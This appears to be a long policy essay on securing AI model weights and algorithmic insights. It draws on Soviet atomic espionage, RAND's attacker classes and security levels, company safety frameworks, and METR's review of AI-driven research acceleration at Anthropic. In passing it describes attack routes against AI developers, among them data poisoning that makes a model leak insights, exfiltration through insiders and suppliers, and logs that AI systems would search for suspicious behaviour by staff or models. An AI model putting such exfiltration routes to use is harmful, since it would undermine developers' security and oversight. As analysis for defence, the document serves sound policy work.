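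Klaus Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, were far more detailed. They included the design that the first Soviet bomb copied, as well as measurements of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not make because they had no plutonium. The scientists still had to check everything, in case Fuchs was wrong or lying. According to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), the best estimates are that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. It tested one in August 1949, so spying saved roughly two or three years. The historian David Holloway has suggested elsewhere that it saved one or two.

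The Soviet Union then needed material to build the stolen design. Fuchs described the bomb in June 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, originally promised one by 1947, but the reactor that made the plutonium did not start until June 1948. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would get enough uranium. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in Germany saved about a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

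The hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because the stolen ideas were misleading. Fuchs had passed on an early American design that did not work. Soviet physicists developed their own and tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans tested theirs. Public information prompted Soviet leaders to act. Beria had left a proposal for the weapon unanswered since the summer of 1949, but he ordered plans as soon as President Truman announced in early 1950 that America would build one. A history published by the CIA also lists the "incalculable advantage" of knowing that a bomb would work among the things that helped the Soviet atomic project. OpenAI gave its competitors similar knowledge when it launched o1.

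The Soviet case supports Aschenbrenner's view that stolen methods can save a serious rival years, but it offers less support for his remedy. He wanted government-grade security, with vetted staff and isolated sites. Los Alamos had much of that, yet Fuchs still passed reports to the Soviets, and American codebreakers did not identify him until 1949.

### How far compute resembles uranium

Compute corresponds to uranium and plutonium in this comparison. A method is useless without compute, and supplying it requires large, visible industrial sites. The Soviet experience fits the earlier calculation, in which a complete leak closes only about a fifth of the gap for a rival with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

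But Fuchs's drawings could not make up for missing plutonium, because a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material however good its design is. In AI, better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a leaked method can partly make up for missing chips.

A shortage of compute may also be harder to escape than a shortage of uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union then looked for uranium and found plenty. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, and very few companies can make them. However, a company can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

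A spy could copy a bomb's design but not its plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights gets the result of all the compute used to train it. Nuclear history can therefore help compare stolen methods with scarce materials, but it has no equivalent to copying weights.

The years after 1945 are probably a closer match to the present than the wartime race, as *Notes on Dark Sun*, a LessWrong post about a history of the hydrogen bomb, suggests. By then both sides knew the technology worked, secrets were leaking, and computing power was a bottleneck for weapons design, as it is for AI today.

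### What the critics think secrecy would cost

Not everyone who ran wartime secrecy wanted it to continue. In September 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, warned Truman in a letter that any secrecy strict enough to shut Russia out would also shut out most American scientists (extracts in Grace 2014, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*). He thought the real secrets were construction and manufacturing details, and he preferred international control to a secret arms race.

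Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, makes a similar objection about AI. If a company lets each employee see only part of the information about its models, fewer people can spot a mistake or suggest an improvement. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers that American companies depend on. Staff who find the rules unbearable can take what they know to a competitor. When he wrote in early 2025, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so any company that slowed down much on its own risked falling behind. He concluded that the drawbacks of protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would probably outweigh the benefits, though some might be worth protecting for a while.

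Aschenbrenner had anticipated the complaint about speed. He argued that research at 90% of full speed was better than losing the whole advantage to theft, and that a sacrifice no company would make alone could still be worthwhile for the country. His 10% slowdown and the 50% that Brundage used to illustrate an intolerable burden are both invented, and how much either matters depends on the length of the lead. If a rival keeps working at its usual pace and learns nothing from the leader, a 10% slowdown uses up a four-month lead in 40 months, and a 50% slowdown uses it up in eight. A two-year lead would last 20 years under the smaller slowdown and four under the larger one. Strict secrecy is therefore much easier to justify with the long lead Aschenbrenner expected than with the short one Brundage saw.

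Brundage also rejects the defeatist view that spies will always get everything. Thieves have never stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and the companies that certify secure websites routinely protect digital keys worth billions. Weights resemble those keys because almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Even a company's own researchers can usually work with a model without being able to copy it, though they need to know the methods to do their jobs. He therefore wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing very strong protection for the most important weights.

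RAND's decision to start with weights is weak evidence that it considered methods less important. In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo was asked why his team had not concentrated on code or algorithms. He said that these and training data needed securing too, but that RAND had decided to "at least start" with weights because they combine the compute, data and methods that go into a model. RAND's later work on algorithmic insights took up part of what he had postponed.

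Some of Aschenbrenner's allies want stricter security than most companies do. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) proposes treating the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets, with security-cleared staff and data centres that the government audits. Arnold, a political scientist who has written books about excessive government secrecy, would leave low-risk models unregulated. That would spare most research the drawbacks Brundage describes. However, researchers may discover a new training method on a small, harmless model, before anyone knows the method needs this protection.

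Another objection is that chips explain more of America's lead than secrets do. Brundage attributed much of the lead over DeepSeek to compute, and the study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues supports this for frontier models. Aschenbrenner argued, however, that this advantage might not last, because China could build power stations and data centres faster than America. If he is right, methods would be most of what America had left to protect. If export controls keep China short of chips, stolen methods will close less of the gap but will also be more valuable to the companies that get them.

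Some people think the world would be safer if powerful AI spread. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restricting powerful models would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that closing models would not keep them from China, because China was good at espionage, and that wide access would let large institutions hold smaller bad actors in check. The argument suited Meta's business, since the company was giving its models away at the time. Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, took a similar view of nuclear weapons. The historian David Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Sakharov never renounced his early work, partly because he believed the world was safer with more than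 one nuclear power.

Sakharov had in mind two governments that could each threaten the other. His reasoning gives some support to letting several accountable developers reach the frontier, but none to giving a dangerous model to anonymous groups, which nobody can deter. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead because he thought a developer one or two years ahead could stop to fix safety problems, while one only a month or two ahead would have to race. It is unclear whether a leader would use the time that way.

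### What has happened since June 2024

Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026, so some of his claims are now ready to check.

| Claim | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies have stopped publishing their advances | American developers publish few training methods; DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many | Right about America |
| Reinforcement learning will be part of the next big advance | OpenAI announced o1 three months later | Right |
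| Offers of $100 million could draw away people who know the secrets | Altman said Meta had made such offers to OpenAI staff; ByteDance and Tencent hired a few senior researchers | Right about the price, but the bidder was American |
| A few American companies will be far ahead, unless their secrets leak | The best open-weight models trail by roughly three to seven months | The gap is small, for disputed reasons |
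| Key breakthroughs will leak to China within 12 to 24 months | DeepSeek published R1 after seven months, with no known theft | Undecided |
| AGI may arrive in 2027 | The date has not passed | Undecided |

The clearest problem for Aschenbrenner's estimates is that the gap is smaller than he expected. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lag of three to seven months amounts to a factor of about two to four, including the leaders' advantage in both chips and methods. He had expected methods alone to account for a factor of 10 to 100. The true gap may be larger, because companies hold back their newest models and because distillation lets followers keep up without learning the methods.

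A small American lead would not by itself disprove his prediction, because he said American companies would be far ahead "unless they instantly leak" their secrets. The lead could be small because the secrets leaked or because they were never worth as much as he thought. The best way to tell is to look at how a rival caught up. For reasoning training, the public evidence favours independent discovery, which better security would not have prevented.

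This does not rule out thefts of other methods. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a 2023 breach in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government. An intelligence service that did the same would have no reason to announce it, and any benefit would look like good engineering to outsiders. Aschenbrenner could also reply that reasoning training was an unusually simple idea, and that the secrets worth protecting are the ones competitors cannot guess from a product launch.

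### When the model can do the research

Aschenbrenner wrote that he worried most about China stealing a model able to do AI research just as such models began to improve each other rapidly. China could then catch up even if it had been far behind. This was speculation in 2024, but by November 2026 the evaluator METR thought AI's help with research had probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

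Faster research makes the same lead more valuable. If methods improve threefold a year, a four-month lead is worth having 1.4 times as much compute. If AI doubles the pace, so that one year brings two years' progress, the same lead is worth having 2.1 times as much compute. Secrets also go out of date sooner. A rival who steals one set of methods falls behind again in half the time, unless its own research speeds up too, so a lasting source inside the company becomes more useful than a single theft of documents.

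A stolen research model could provide that speed-up. Like a stolen method, and unlike ordinary stolen weights, it could improve every model the thief trained afterwards. If it let the thief make two years' progress in one, improving efficiency ninefold instead of threefold, the thief's methods would be three times as efficient after a year as they would otherwise have been, the same gain as from stealing every method of a company a year ahead.

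A stolen model may also expose its developer's secrets. Delaney and Acharya mention an internal coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data. Someone who copied the weights of such a model could ask it how the company's systems work and might get a useful answer. Leaked methods can also have the same effect as a stolen model, since a rival with enough chips could use them to train its own automated researcher.

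Outsiders will find it unusually hard to keep track of these models. Delaney and Acharya expect companies to keep their best research models private, because selling access would help competitors. A free equivalent may not appear after a few months, and the public may not know that the model exists. Yet a company that relies on automated research has to run a great many copies of its model, and a thief needs to find only one poorly protected site. Aschenbrenner noted that the machines for running models would probably outnumber those for training them, and that companies might protect the machines for running models less carefully.

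The usefulness of a stolen research model still depends on how many chips the thief has. Automated researchers need compute to run and far more to test their ideas, so a rival with a hundredth of the leader's chips could run only about a hundredth as many copies and experiments. A small criminal group would gain a capable model but could do hardly any research with it, while a government with large data centres could immediately put many copies to work on research. Delaney and Acharya worry about China in particular, because it could supply the electricity to do this on an enormous scale.

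## What it would take to protect each: RAND's plans of 2024 and 2026

Two RAND reports describe what the security Aschenbrenner wanted would involve. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted its scheme to algorithmic insights. Both reports set out what a company would probably have to do to keep out a given kind of attacker, but not how much security it needs.

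### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND sorts attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level has the same number as the class of attack it is meant to stop.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | What the matching level should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely stop them |
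| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely stop most |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or one insider | Up to $1 million | Likely stop them |
| 4 | State hacking groups and intelligence agencies on ordinary operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Likely stop most |
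| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | Plausibly stop most |

A company that stops "most" such operations at level 4 could still be breached, because the leading states can each run more than 100 of them a year. If its defences stop nine in ten, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

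RAND also defined the classes in 2024, on the assumption that an attacker's skill comes from people. The free model GLM-5.3 has since turned a Firefox repair into a working attack for about $1,000, the whole budget of a class 1 attacker. Stealing a model takes much more than breaking a browser, and defenders can use the same tools, but an amateur with a good open-weight model may now belong in a higher class. A company would then need stronger protection to stay at the same security level.

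Companies don't publish enough about their security for outsiders to grade it properly. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 or reaching level 3, with a few starting on level 4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from 2026, puts them at roughly level 3, which should be enough to stop criminals and insiders but not states. But it also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the incident suggests that a supplier can undo a company's own precautions.

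### Why weights are easier to guard

The weights of a frontier model fill a terabyte or more, and a company can keep every copy on a few guarded servers. RAND bans weights from laptops starting at level 2. At level 3, researchers work with the model through software designed to make copying the weights difficult. Most of them lose little, because they need the model's answers rather than its weights.

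Because the file is so large, physically limiting how fast data can leave the server room also helps protect it. If the only cable out carried one megabyte a second, copying the smaller version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes, would take 16 days even if the cable carried nothing else, and somebody would probably notice. RAND's level 4 puts this kind of limit in hardware, so that an intruder who controls all the software still can't raise it.

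The experts disagreed sharply about such limits in 2024. Some thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it for no benefit. Each view makes sense for a different kind of model. At four bytes per token, a limit of one megabyte a second allows about 22 billion tokens a day. That is 22 million tokens each for 1,000 researchers, but only 43 each for 500 million customers. A strict limit would therefore interfere much less with legitimate work if the company used the model only internally.

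It doesn't protect an insight. A 1,000-word description of a training method takes up about six kilobytes, which the same cable would carry in six milliseconds. The method can also leak without the cable. It may be in code on dozens of laptops, in design documents and chat messages, on a whiteboard, and in the heads of everyone who uses it, any of whom could pass it on in a short conversation.

### Six properties of an insight

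Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect. Transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies all six to a compact insight and a large one. The compact insight is that simple right-or-wrong rewards, used at large scale, are enough to train a strong model to reason. The large one is the complete software and settings for a company's biggest training runs.

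| Property | Right-or-wrong rewards for reasoning | A complete training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how much information is it? | A sentence or two | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access: who needs it for their job? | Everyone who works on reasoning training | Many engineers, though most need only a part |
| Medium: where does it exist? | Heads, conversations, documents and code | Mostly code and settings, plus the skill to run them |
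| Observability: can outsiders detect it? | OpenAI's o1 revealed the general approach | Hardly at all |
| Transferability: does it work elsewhere? | Yes, on any strong base model | Partly, since much of it may suit one company's chips |
| Shelf life: how long is it worth having? | About four months after o1's launch | Probably longer, though engineers keep replacing parts |

A spy could memorise the compact insight and use it almost anywhere. Stealing the pipeline would mean moving many files, which would give the company a chance to notice. The thief would then have to adapt it to other hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

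Shelf life also affects how long an idea is worth protecting. An idea that a product will reveal at launch mainly needs protection before then, and restricting staff for years to protect it would be wasteful.

Each of RAND's security levels combines measures against every route that the matching class of attacker could use. RAND doesn't recommend a separate measure for each kind of insight, because one insight usually exists in several forms. For example, a training recipe that is in a code library, an internal document and three people's memories is exposed to hacking, document theft and careless conversation.

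### What 20 experts thought

The 2026 report rests mainly on the judgement of 20 specialists. They filled in worksheets and discussed them at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten attended in person and ten contributed remotely. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. For each type of attack, the specialists answered yes or no on whether each class of attacker could carry it out and whether defences would reduce the risk. RAND converted the answers to a five-point scale and compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences. Where the two didn't match, it adjusted the security levels.

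The result is a list of 44 types of attack in nine categories, including stolen credentials, compromised suppliers, physical access and human sources. RAND carried 38 of them over from its work on weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees
- people drawn into revealing something in conversation
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- somebody looking over a researcher's shoulder
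- tampering with training data so that a model gives insights away

All but the last depend on a person being able to see, hear or remember an insight, whereas nobody could steal a terabyte of model weights by glancing at a screen.

Human sources worried the experts most. They thought even class 1 attackers could get in through former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems, staff who fall for a deception, and tampered open-source software. Most of these routes work because the defender has made a mistake, so a company can prevent many attacks with ordinary care before it spends anything on shielded rooms. The experts thought attackers in classes 1 and 2 would find it much harder to tamper with hardware, which takes physical access or connections in manufacturing.

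Security staff at AI companies raised the newer concern that an internal coding assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another, even without an attack.

These findings are a reasonable but rough guide to where a company should look first. RAND lists one panel member as an expert in AI research, one in AI safety and the rest in branches of security, so the people who would have to work under the strictest rules had very little say in designing them. RAND published its feasibility scores for each type of attack in 2024. The 2026 report refers readers to an appendix for the new scores, but that appendix covers a different subject, so readers can't see how close the judgements were. The workshop took place 14 months before publication and almost a year before Claude Mythos Preview.

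The larger gap is that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues neither measure the harm from any theft nor say which insights deserve protection. A company can learn from them how to keep a training recipe from a foreign intelligence service, but not whether the recipe is worth the effort. To decide that, the company would need to know how much compute the recipe saves and how soon rivals will discover it themselves. Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary too widely to help much.

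### One question at five levels of security

The main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person or system can reach only the part it needs. To show how this would work at each level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues return to their hypothetical company, where a colleague answered a researcher's question by pasting a whole training recipe into a chat channel. The researcher, Dr Chen, works on a different team, which has to decide what training data to prioritise.

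At level 1 the company has good passwords, encryption and security software, but Chen and every other employee can still open the recipe. An intruder who takes over any employee's account gets the same access.

At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends her a summary of how the recipe responds to different data. She gets what she needs after a short delay, and an intruder in her account would find the summary but not the recipe. No software enforces this arrangement, so it depends entirely on managers using good judgement.

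Level 3 formalizes the custom. The recipe is now in a compartment code-named ALPINE, and Chen's work is in another called SUMMIT. Only people on ALPINE's list can open its files, and they have signed a separate confidentiality agreement. One of them writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques and sends it to SUMMIT through a channel that records the transfer. The monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has gone from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. A spy who kept asking for material from different compartments would leave a conspicuous record. The company also restricts copying and pasting, which Linwei Ding used to get around Google's monitoring.

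At level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Chen's copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. Her computer's operating system tracks the files she makes from it and stops her from saving them anywhere unauthorised. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controlled every SUMMIT server would learn nothing about ALPINE beyond what was in the summaries ALPINE had sent.

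At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Administrators without technical clearance pass on her question. Two researchers in a separate, shielded building write the answer, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it on a disk to a handover point, with two people required to be present. A question that once took one chat message could easily take days. In return, an enemy has to recruit somebody or break into a building separately for each compartment.

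The levels are cumulative, and they affect much more than requests like Chen's.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | The company manages every phone and laptop that reaches sensitive systems | No personal devices, and almost no USB drives | No outside electronics or Wi-Fi in secure areas | Work only on isolated networks |
| Remote work | Allowed under set rules | Allowed on company devices | Only from approved offices | Banned |
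| Travel | No special rules | No special rules | Needs approval, especially for risky destinations | Restricted, with some trips banned |
| Monitoring | Standard security software | Software that flags unusual behaviour, and spot checks of desks | Records of entry, travel and communications, and searches on leaving | As level 4, and staff may have to live on site |
| Who can see the most sensitive insights | Teams that need them | Named people who have signed a special agreement | Nobody alone | People with government clearance or the equivalent, usually in one compartment only |

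Staff at level 4 also have to report relationships that a spy might exploit, submit papers and blog posts for review, and take holidays so that a colleague covering for them might notice something odd. They can't use AI coding assistants that run on another company's servers. A frontier developer could use its own model instead, but a coding assistant is helpful partly because it can read everything. If work were strictly compartmented, each compartment would probably need a separate assistant that had no access to the others' work.

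### What dividing up the secrets achieves

Sella Nevo illustrates the benefit with an example about trust. If 200 researchers all know all of a company's secrets, and each is 98% sure not to leak, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 98%, and that one person could give away everything.

If the company divides the same people and secrets into ten compartments of 20 people, each compartment has a 33% chance of leaking (1 − 0.98^20). The chance of at least one leak stays the same, but on average the company loses a third of its secrets instead of nearly all of them. The chance that all ten compartments leak is about 1 in 60,000. A real spy, though, would choose whom to approach, starting with the most valuable compartment.

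This works well for a training pipeline, which a company can divide among teams, but badly for an insight that fits in a sentence, because the engineers who apply it need to know all of it. The only way to protect such an insight is to tell fewer people. The chance of a leak is 33% if 20 people know it and about 10% if five do, but limiting it to five people also means that only those five can use it.

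### The argument over cost

The experts in both studies mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, which are close to what any careful company does, but disagreed much more about the higher levels. In 2024 some thought RAND's level 3 would keep out every class of attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder a class 5 operation. Some insisted that a company had to cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens, and others thought this was unnecessary or impossible.

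The 2026 panel split partly by profession over soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Most members from intelligence considered these essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. By contrast, the two sides in the argument about productivity largely agreed on the facts. Both accepted that strong security would be very expensive and that weaker security would not stop a state. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the expense, a question RAND leaves open.

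Neither study measured how much the rules would slow research, and some of the drawbacks are easy to overlook. At level 4, for example, a company circulates slightly altered versions of its training recipes to trace leaks. A researcher who trusted an altered setting could waste an expensive experiment.

Thiergart helps to lead the SL5 Task Force, which wants American developers to be able to reach level 5, but she thinks that compartmentalisation as strict as the government's would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She adds that American security clearances take too long, that companies depend on many foreign staff, and that hardly any leading engineers would move to a remote site. RAND's level 5 for insights would face all of these problems, because it would limit some insights to people cleared by a single country.

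The Task Force has since drafted a standard that tries to reduce the burden. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts the most important weights in "enclaves", each inside one building. Only approved code runs there, nobody can write programs interactively, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave. Around the enclaves is a larger network, also cut off from the internet, where people and AI models can run experiments with less review. This network protects methods, but less strictly than the enclaves protect the weights.

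This would still be a big change for researchers. They would have to work in sealed rooms with no wireless devices and almost no windows, and anyone without the highest internal clearance would need an escort. Thiergart and colleagues also admit they don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Their data limit may even rule out training one model across several sites, because any data above the limit would have to travel on encrypted disks.

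They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. In 2024 RAND called level 5 security for weights "currently not possible". IFP, a Washington think tank, proposed reaching it with government-owned data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. IFP argues that a company that paid for such security on its own would fall behind competitors that did not, so the government should help build the option now and decide later whether to use it.

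Building first and deciding later makes sense for weights, since a secure data centre can stand ready until a model needs it. It makes less sense for methods. A company can move its files into compartments in a few months, but a thousand employees may still know what the files contain. Compartments set up in an emergency would therefore mainly protect whatever the company discovered afterwards.

### Why a company might guard its weights more heavily

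Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build each level for insights on top of the matching level for weights, partly because the same passwords, encryption and monitoring protect both, and partly because exposed weights would reveal some of the methods the company was protecting.

A company can reasonably choose to protect its weights more strictly than its insights. RAND gives the example of a developer that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. There are other good reasons for this choice. Few people need direct access to the weights, so the strictest rules for weights disrupt relatively few people's work, while level 4 for insights changes how almost every researcher works. Many methods also become public within months whatever the company does.

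The choice looks much worse if the company's main worry is a state with large data centres. Level 2 is meant to stop one capable hacker with $10,000, so an intelligence service that failed to get the weights could take the methods instead. Strong protection for weights would not do much to prevent this, because RAND's plan for them covers research on large trained models but not work on smaller ones, and a valuable method may be tested only on smaller models for its first months.

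The scheme fits developers of open-weight models least well. RAND acknowledges that once Moonshot or DeepSeek has published a model, guarding the remaining copies is pointless. Such a company mainly has its methods and data left to protect, so it can't follow the usual order of securing the weights first.

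## What developers must protect, and what secrecy costs: safety rules and METR's review of Anthropic

RAND's security levels are voluntary. A developer's obligations come from its published safety policy and a few laws, and nearly all of those obligations concern model weights.

### Security duties in five sets of rules

Three leading companies have published policies on how they will protect their models as the models become more dangerous: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI has a safety and security chapter, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's law SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies revise their policies often (Anthropic issued five versions between February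 and July 2026), so the table gives the date of each text.

| Rules | What the security duties cover | What triggers them | Attackers they address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Theft of model weights" | A model that could help make chemical or biological weapons, or that greatly speeds up AI research | Small teams at first, later groups backed by leading states |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company systems in general, without singling out methods | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | No single class |
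| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weights | A model that reaches a "critical capability level" | RAND level 2 for weapons and hacking, level 3 or 4 for models that speed up or automate AI research |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | "Unreleased model parameters", meaning weights, and the machines that hold them | A model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act | Insiders, outsiders other than states, and anyone else the company expects |
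| SB 53, September 2025 | "Unreleased model weights" | More than 10^26 training operations, by a company with revenue above $500 million | Insiders and outsiders, with no level set |

SB 53 requires a company to publish its approach to security and follow it, but sets no minimum standard. The company has to report a theft of weights to the state only if someone is hurt or killed as a result, and never has to report the theft of a method. The EU Code is stricter about reporting and requires companies to report serious breaches within five days. But it exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

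Anthropic goes into the most detail about attackers. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should be able to show that individuals and small teams would not become much more dangerous by using the model or stealing its weights. Once a model can dramatically speed up AI research, the developer should be able to show the same for teams backed by the leading states. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That looks too low. RAND meant level 4 to protect against intelligence agencies' ordinary operations and level 5 to protect against their top-priority ones, and a model that can do AI research would surely be a top priority.

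These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its own plans for that stage include researching unconventional security measures and keeping complete logs of important development work. AI systems would search these logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or by the models themselves. The logs could also protect training methods by exposing an employee who copied them, although that is not their stated purpose.

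Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still lists non-binding plans from October 2024 to use several clearance levels to control which employees could see "training techniques and hyperparameters". (Hyperparameters are the settings of a training run.) In May 2025, however, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the attackers that its main security standard had to stop. RAND's experts considered human sources the most worrying way for methods to leak, so this exclusion leaves methods more exposed than weights.

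### Why the rules stop at weights

Google DeepMind concentrates on protecting weights because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards and use any dangerous abilities the model has. Someone who has only a training method must first train a model. It therefore makes sense for a rule meant to prevent terrorism or crime to start with weights.

Weights are also easier to regulate. A file has a clear location and a known list of people who can open it. A rule about methods would have to specify which ones deserve protection, and RAND has not answered that question. RAND published its levels for weights in 2024, but its version for algorithmic insights came out only in July 2026, the month Anthropic's policy took effect. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that such company policies became a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The laws'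 focus on weights therefore probably came from the companies.

Lawmakers may also assume that companies will guard their methods anyway because competitors want them, and to some extent companies will. But a company mostly considers its own losses. If a foreign government used a stolen training recipe to build better weapons, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the company has too little reason to pay to prevent it.

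Proposals to protect training methods range from RAND's voluntary security levels for insights to Arnold's plan to treat the riskiest methods as state secrets, but none is law. A much smaller step would be for each company to publish its target security level for methods, as Google DeepMind does for weights. A company that chose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods would then have to defend the difference.

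### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy may barely mention methods, but the company guards some knowledge of them very closely, as became clear in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The size of the speedup affects the company's security duties, because a dramatic acceleration triggers the recommendation about level 4. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research.

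Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

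In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3x or as high as 3x.

The public evidence is mainly an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's models had gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, for instance about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late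 2025, which makes its later progress look faster.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, but researchers told METR of "signs of life" in that direction.

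### What a doubling implies for methods

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons from the study's result that if training compute is growing no faster than before, methods must be improving more than twice as fast as before for the total pace to have doubled.

Anthropic's policy illustrates this with a numerical example. Suppose compute and methods each normally improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase. If compute still grew only threefold, methods would have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Cotra estimates that methods are improving about two to three times as fast as usual.

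The researchers' own work must have sped up by even more, because testing an idea takes compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The two estimates roughly agree, but this is only weak support for either, since METR considered the polls very loose evidence and the formula is a simplification.

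If methods improved 27-fold a year, a four-month lead would be worth three times as much compute, instead of 1.4 times at the usual threefold rate. This is only an illustration, because test scores don't convert precisely into compute, but it suggests why Anthropic was unwilling to let competitors read about its progress.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they hid.

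| Question | METR's published answer | What readers can check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are test scores rising? | 1.9 times the earlier rate | The method and the effect of other assumptions |
| How fast are abilities improving overall? | About twice the earlier rate | Only the part based on test scores |
| How much of this is due to AI? | About 80% | Very little, because Anthropic redacted much of the reasoning |
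| How much are Anthropic's methods improving? | None | Nothing |
| What might slow progress down? | No clear obstacle, as Mowshowitz summarises it | Very little, because Anthropic redacted the details |
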